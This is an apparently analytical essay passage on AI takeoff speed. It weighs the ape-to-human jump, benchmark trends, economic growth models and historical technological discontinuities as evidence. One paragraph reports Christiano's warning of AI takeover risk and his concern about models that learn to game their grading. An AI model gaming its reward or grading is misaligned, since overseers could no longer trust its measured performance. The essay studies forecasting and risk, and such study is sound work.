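The fossils also weaken the impression of a leap, because they show that Yudkowsky's missing intermediates once existed. *Homo erectus* had a brain larger than a chimpanzee's and smaller than ours, made better tools than any ape, and spread across much of Asia. The gap between living apes and humans looks so wide partly because the species in between died out, and humans may have contributed to their extinction.

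### How much one jump can show

Christiano made a brief remark about probability that limits the whole argument: the prior probability of his explanation puts an upper bound on how much we can learn about intelligence from the human jump. Let q be the probability that, if intelligence has no threshold, a change in selection or culture would produce a jump anyway. The likelihood of a jump without a threshold is then at least q. Since no likelihood exceeds 1, the Bayes factor in favour of a threshold can't be more than

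1/q

Someone who gives Christiano's or Pope's explanation a probability of 25% cannot get a factor above 4.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a threshold in intelligence would produce an abrupt jump 90% of the time. Without a threshold, a jump would occur 90% of the time if selection or culture changes suddenly, and 10% of the time if neither does. Suppose also that someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a threshold exists.

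| Probability that selection or culture changes suddenly | Likelihood of a jump without a threshold | Bayes factor for a threshold | Probability of a threshold after seeing the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 5 | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 44% |
| 90% | 82% | 1.1 | 32% |

Only someone who finds the rival explanations implausible learns much from this case. The evidence from children, orangutans and stone tools makes 10% look far too low for q, though it doesn't give an exact value. A factor of about 2 is therefore easier to defend than a factor of 5.

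The table also helps with the dispute between Pope and Mowshowitz. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, Pope wrote that Soares treats a jump as nearly certain if intelligence has a general tendency to leap and nearly impossible if it does not, whereas Pope thinks it was nearly certain in both cases. Mowshowitz had asked what people would believe if civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years. They would surely have become less worried about a sudden leap in AI, so the jump that did happen must be at least some evidence for such a leap.

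Both are nearly right. In the last row of the table, the jump raises the probability of a threshold only from 30% to 32%, because Pope's explanation also predicted a jump. A gradual history would have been strong evidence against a threshold, lowering the probability to 19%. Pope rejects the comparison because he considers Mowshowitz's gradual world almost impossible, and for someone that confident, the jump barely changes the probability.

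Even if human evolution crossed a threshold, AI may have already passed it or may never meet it. If the probability of such a threshold is 44% and there is an even chance that it still lies ahead of AI, the probability of a similar jump in AI is 22%. This estimate leaves out jumps that AI could make for reasons unrelated to human evolution.

### What the measurements of AI show

Forecasters no longer have to rely on the comparison with apes, because they can measure AI directly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, up from the previous record of 169. Epoch AI judged that the new score beat the earlier trend, but the 5-point gain equals only about four months of progress at the earlier rate, whereas a jump worth ten years would have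 been 140 points.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people need for the software tasks that the models can complete. In 2025 it reported that this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the trend has been roughly exponential, but they point to more abrupt advances, such as AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol.

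According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 four years later was 1.8 trillion. That is about five fourfold increases, and a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The models improved enormously, but no single increase left every other AI as far behind as humans left chimpanzees. Pope adds that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing. Parameters are not neurons, so the comparison is rough, but it is evidence against a sudden leap in ability from size alone over that range.

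None of these trends rules out a threshold. A graph of our ancestors' brain size would also have been fairly smooth, but nobody could have predicted the Moon landing from it. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would not have been obvious from the outside when primates became capable of civilisation. An index of test scores could keep rising by 14 points a year while AI's effects on the world changed abruptly, for example when AIs became reliable enough to work without supervision. METR's measure is somewhat closer to practical use, but it still consists of test tasks.

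The trends make it less likely that AI will show little general ability until it suddenly becomes superhuman, as one version of the ape argument predicts. They are also better evidence about the next year or two than the jump from apes to humans, because they come from AI systems themselves and contain many observations. This advantage shrinks as forecasts extend further ahead.

### Continuous progress can still be fast

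Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with the takeoff Yudkowsky expects. Christiano defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Ngo remarked that both men expect something much faster than most people do.

Steady exponential growth can also produce large changes quickly, without a jump. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it takes a little over six years to go from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with bacteria in a dish, which take a day or two to become visible and only hours more to cover it. They also say that their case for the danger of superhuman AI does not depend on a sudden takeoff, which would mainly leave less time to respond.

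Christiano takes little comfort from continuity. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that he worries about training that rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and about models that learn to game the grading. This also bears on his reply to the ape argument. Developers may want useful AI, but they can select only for what they measure. The more what they measure differs from what they want, the more likely training is to produce abilities nobody was looking for, which is what Christiano thinks happened to the apes.

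## Farming, industry and other breaks in technological history

Besides apes, people cite economic history as a precedent for an AI takeoff. For nearly all of the past two million years, the human economy grew too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Growth sped up once people began to farm, and sped up far more after the Industrial Revolution. If this has happened twice, AI might make it happen again. How much we can learn from this history depends partly on whether it contains two separate breaks or one long acceleration.

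### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, had already turned this history into a numerical forecast. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised in 2000, divides the past into growth modes. Within each mode, the economy doubles at a steady rate. A new kind of economy grows faster inside the old one and eventually becomes large enough to determine the overall growth rate. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC. For earlier periods, he used the size of the largest animal brains.

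| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next transition brings a similar increase in speed, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". At one doubling every two weeks, the economy would be about 67 million times larger after a year.

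The forecast is much less precise than it looks, because only two of the three increases in speed involve an economy. If the logarithms of such increases follow a bell curve, those two alone give a standard 95% range of about 50 minutes to 12 years for the next doubling time. Adding the growth of animal brains narrows the range to between 3 days and 8 weeks. Most of the precision therefore comes from treating brain growth as economic growth, and Hanson admits that the two are not directly comparable.

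The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also a projection, not a measured rate. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and his model implied that growth would speed up. But Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. If we use 19 years instead of 6.3, the two economic transitions imply a next doubling time of between four weeks and five months.

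Hanson tried a second version with an extra mode between farming and industry, and it fitted the data almost as well. It gave a range of under three weeks to four years for the next doubling time. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), had given one month to four years.

The model is even less useful for predicting when the next mode will arrive. If industry had produced as much growth as hunting or farming did before being replaced, its successor should have appeared in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting the growth gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson tested the model on data up to 1900, the version with the extra mode predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. This impressive result tests how well the model extends a mode that had already begun, whereas the AI forecast depends on predicting a new one.

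### One accelerating curve

Growth may instead have been speeding up all along. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves faster when there are more people. And population expands until the available technology can feed no more. Together they imply that

growth rate of population ∝ population

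The growth rate here keeps rising, unlike in exponential growth, where it is constant. Kremer's figures roughly fit this pattern. Population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, a 42-fold increase, while its growth rate rose about 12-fold. By 1960 population had risen another 18-fold and its growth rate another 36-fold. Birth rates fell soon afterwards, and the relationship no longer held.

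Kremer also found a way to get several cases out of human history. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. When Europeans reached these places thousands of years later, the regions that had begun with more people had more advanced technology, as the model predicts. The regions are few, and they also differed in their crops and animals, but comparing them does not require knowing how fast the world's population was growing in 5000 BC.

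Growth of the kind Kremer described reaches infinity on a specific date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced, apparently as a joke, that the world would end on Friday 13 November 2026. When that day came, the world's population was a little over 8 billion.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) replaces population with world output, Y, and adds random shocks such as plagues and wars. Without the shocks and a small term for depreciation, the equation is

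growth rate of output = s × Yᴮ

where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth accelerates and output becomes infinite in a finite time. From data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047 or ever, because new inventions take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited flow of energy. In one of his simulations, rapid growth uses up natural resources and the economy collapses. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests. It might shoot upwards, most plausibly because of AI, or crash.

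The predicted date of the explosion depends on the choice of data. Adding estimates back to 1 million BC gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the figures after 1950 are ten-yearly or yearly. The same model gives 2175 when applied to population and a date before 6600 BC when applied to output per person.

Recent growth has also been much too slow for the curve. Ignoring the shocks and depreciation, the time left until infinity is

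1 / (B × current growth rate)

To get there by 2047, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had averaged less than 4% since 2000, and at that rate the formula gives a date around 2070.

When Roodman fitted the model only to the years before 1820, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of its simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, and every figure since 1990 was low. The 19th century therefore looks more like a break than random variation around a smooth curve, which gives some support to Hanson's view.

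An observation selection effect may also be involved. Starting from 1 million BC, Roodman's model gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. The model may be a poor description of prehistory, but Roodman also points out that only a species that did take off would have researchers to study the question.

### How good are the ancient figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the data are good enough to distinguish one acceleration from several jumps. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC from an earlier book, whose estimates for that period seem to come from a single speculative paragraph. Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological data and found almost no evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution. Fitting an equation like Roodman's to pre-1700 population data gave an exponent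 between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range consistent with no acceleration.

One wrong number could make population growth appear to accelerate. In Kremer's table, population grew 2.5-fold between AD 1 and 1500, a pace of about 450-fold per 10,000 years. It grew only 42-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, so growth seems to have sped up. But if the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the earlier growth was 64-fold and the later pace was only about 30-fold per 10,000 years, so growth did not speed up.

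In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano accepted that errors of this size were likely, but argued that throwing out bad data only returns people to their priors. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, a period with better data. A model with three separate modes also has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong.

Garfinkel answered that a gradual change from a farming economy to an industrial one would look like acceleration while it was happening. Population also surged after 1500 partly because of a one-time event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. His own prior came from how different the two economies were. Industrial societies burn fossil fuels, educate most of their people and organise research, and farming societies did none of this on a large scale. Christiano replied that a long list of causes should produce a smooth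 curve unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thought they did all change within the same few centuries, but conceded that historians' explanations are not very satisfying.

Garfinkel seems right about the data, and he claimed only that the two readings were about equally plausible. But Christiano's conclusion from history was just that growth may or may not speed up again. Separate growth modes would not rule out another acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if a new mode caused the last acceleration, we should ask whether a still faster mode is possible. Garfinkel's criticism does, however, undermine any forecast that gives a date.

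### Ten large jumps

Although world output has only one history, researchers can compare the histories of many individual technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in the records of ships, bridges, explosives and other inventions. The group extended each earlier trend and calculated how many years it would have taken to reach the new record. It classed a jump as large if it exceeded a century of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure obvious.

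Ten events passed both tests, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a new class of superconductors and the atomic bomb.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found at least one large jump in 15 of 38 trends, counting jumps whether or not they were robust. This doesn't show that 39% of technologies jump, because the researchers mostly chose cases that already looked abrupt. Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for good examples. If there are 1,000 comparable trends and the researchers found every one with a jump, the true share is 1.5%. AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as a loose upper bound. Stephen Hawking's initials in the microwave sky involve the same selection problem, although here the researchers were open about looking for oddities.

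The ten events are not fully independent either. Four involve getting something across the Atlantic faster. A fifth involves the enormous steamship *Great Eastern*, which later laid the cable for one of those four.

The *Great Eastern* also shows that how far ahead of its time a technology seems depends on the trend it is compared with. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a steady exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was some 400 years early. But those warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not stay on the curve, and nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

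Even a biased collection is useful for studying how jumps happen. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but none could compete for the Atlantic speed record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Anyone tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this. AI's usefulness could jump in the same way once AI no longer needs supervision.

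Other jumps happened because hardly anyone had been trying to improve the measure that jumped. In the First World War, German engineers built a gun that fired shells 25 miles into the air. The previous record was about one mile. They wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted small shells and poor accuracy to do it.

### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives had doubled twice, from half that of TNT, weight for weight, to twice that of TNT. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a further 11 doublings that would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. In *AI Timelines*, AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years. But the bombs were so expensive that they did not clearly deliver more explosive power for the money.

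Grace suggests several reasons for the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so they could not have started with a useful bomb a hundredth of the size.

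We can look for the same conditions in AI. Companies have spent heavily on it for years and have already sold many weaker versions, so a jump caused by a sudden rush of money is less likely. Someone could still discover a far better method that works only above a certain scale. We can't estimate how likely that is from the history of explosives, because nobody could have predicted fission from earlier progress in explosives.

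### Slow factories and fast laboratories

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from past technologies. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and learning to use them in organisations, which takes much longer. Electricity, for example, did little for productivity for almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

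This argument draws on more cases than Hanson's, but it also depends on a reference class. Factory owners had to tear out machinery to use electricity, whereas a company can give a million customers a new AI model overnight. Those customers still have to change how they work, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is slow. But AI developers can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it.

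Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect the acceleration to begin there. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they ask what would happen if AI did all the research needed to improve AI software, with no increase in the number of chips. The answer depends mainly on a quantity they call r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles.

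Suppose that twice as efficient software provides twice as much AI research. The next doubling then has twice the effort behind it, but needs 2 to the power 1/r times as much research. Each doubling therefore takes the length of the previous one multiplied by

2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two months when r is 1.2 and more than two years when r is 0.8. Roodman's equation describes the same process, with B equal to 1 − 1/r, but Eth and Davidson could use measurements of software progress instead of guesses about ancient populations. They concluded that r was probably above 1, but stressed that the estimates were uncertain.

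An answer that changes so much between 0.8 and 1.2 is hard to rely on. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises economic models in which AI replaces all human labour for a similar reason. The models predict explosive growth if returns are slightly above a critical value and ordinary growth if they are slightly below it.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that arguments for this claim assume far too much growth, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off, as the world's population has begun to do.

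Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, compared with fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold.

The chip figures support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. If total research grew in step with yearly effort, r for chips was about 5. Research became much less productive, yet r stayed far above the level Eth and Davidson's argument requires. Diminishing returns rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough. However, the figure for chips does not apply to AI software, where r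 could also fall as the easier improvements run out.

Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. If AI speeds up a share f of the work enormously and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole process can become at most

1/(1 − f)

times as fast. For 90% of the work, the limit is 10 times. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and faster thinking does not make more chips available. Eth and Davidson discuss this problem, but nobody has measured how far clever researchers can get with a fixed supply of computing.

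A limit of 10 would still allow a decade of progress in a year. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent more modest advances, so his argument is much stronger against an intelligence explosion lasting through many orders of magnitude than against a few years of very fast progress.

His demand for extraordinary evidence is harder to assess, because people disagree about what is extraordinary. Davidson's 2021 Coefficient Giving report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, includes an argument from ignorance, which is that growth has increased greatly over history and we do not fully understand why, so we should give some probability to its increasing again. This seems a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it supports only a modest prior, and two past transitions can't raise that prior very far.

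### Research and growth in 2026

Sarma and colleagues think the most important early sign of a rapid advance is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should change their minds if AI systems automate more than half of that research. But AI developers can best measure the speedup, and they have commercial reasons not to publish the results. Sarma and colleagues therefore want these companies to agree on a standard way of tracking it.

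Asking researchers how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to find out. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks and let them use AI on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason not to trust people's impressions of their own speed.

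World output is still growing by around 3% a year, below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but so would Eth and Davidson, who argue that progress would first speed up inside a few companies. The current growth rate therefore gives a Bayes factor close to 1 between the two positions for now. Many AI researchers also expect a long delay between capability and use. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Those answers are already old, and changing the wording of the questions can move them by 10 to 15 years.

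The score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index that beat the earlier trend in November 2026 is closer to the right kind of evidence. But companies were also using more chips, so the higher score does not show that research itself has sped up. To show that, researchers would have to measure how quickly models improve with the same amount of training compute, and how much human and AI research each improvement takes.
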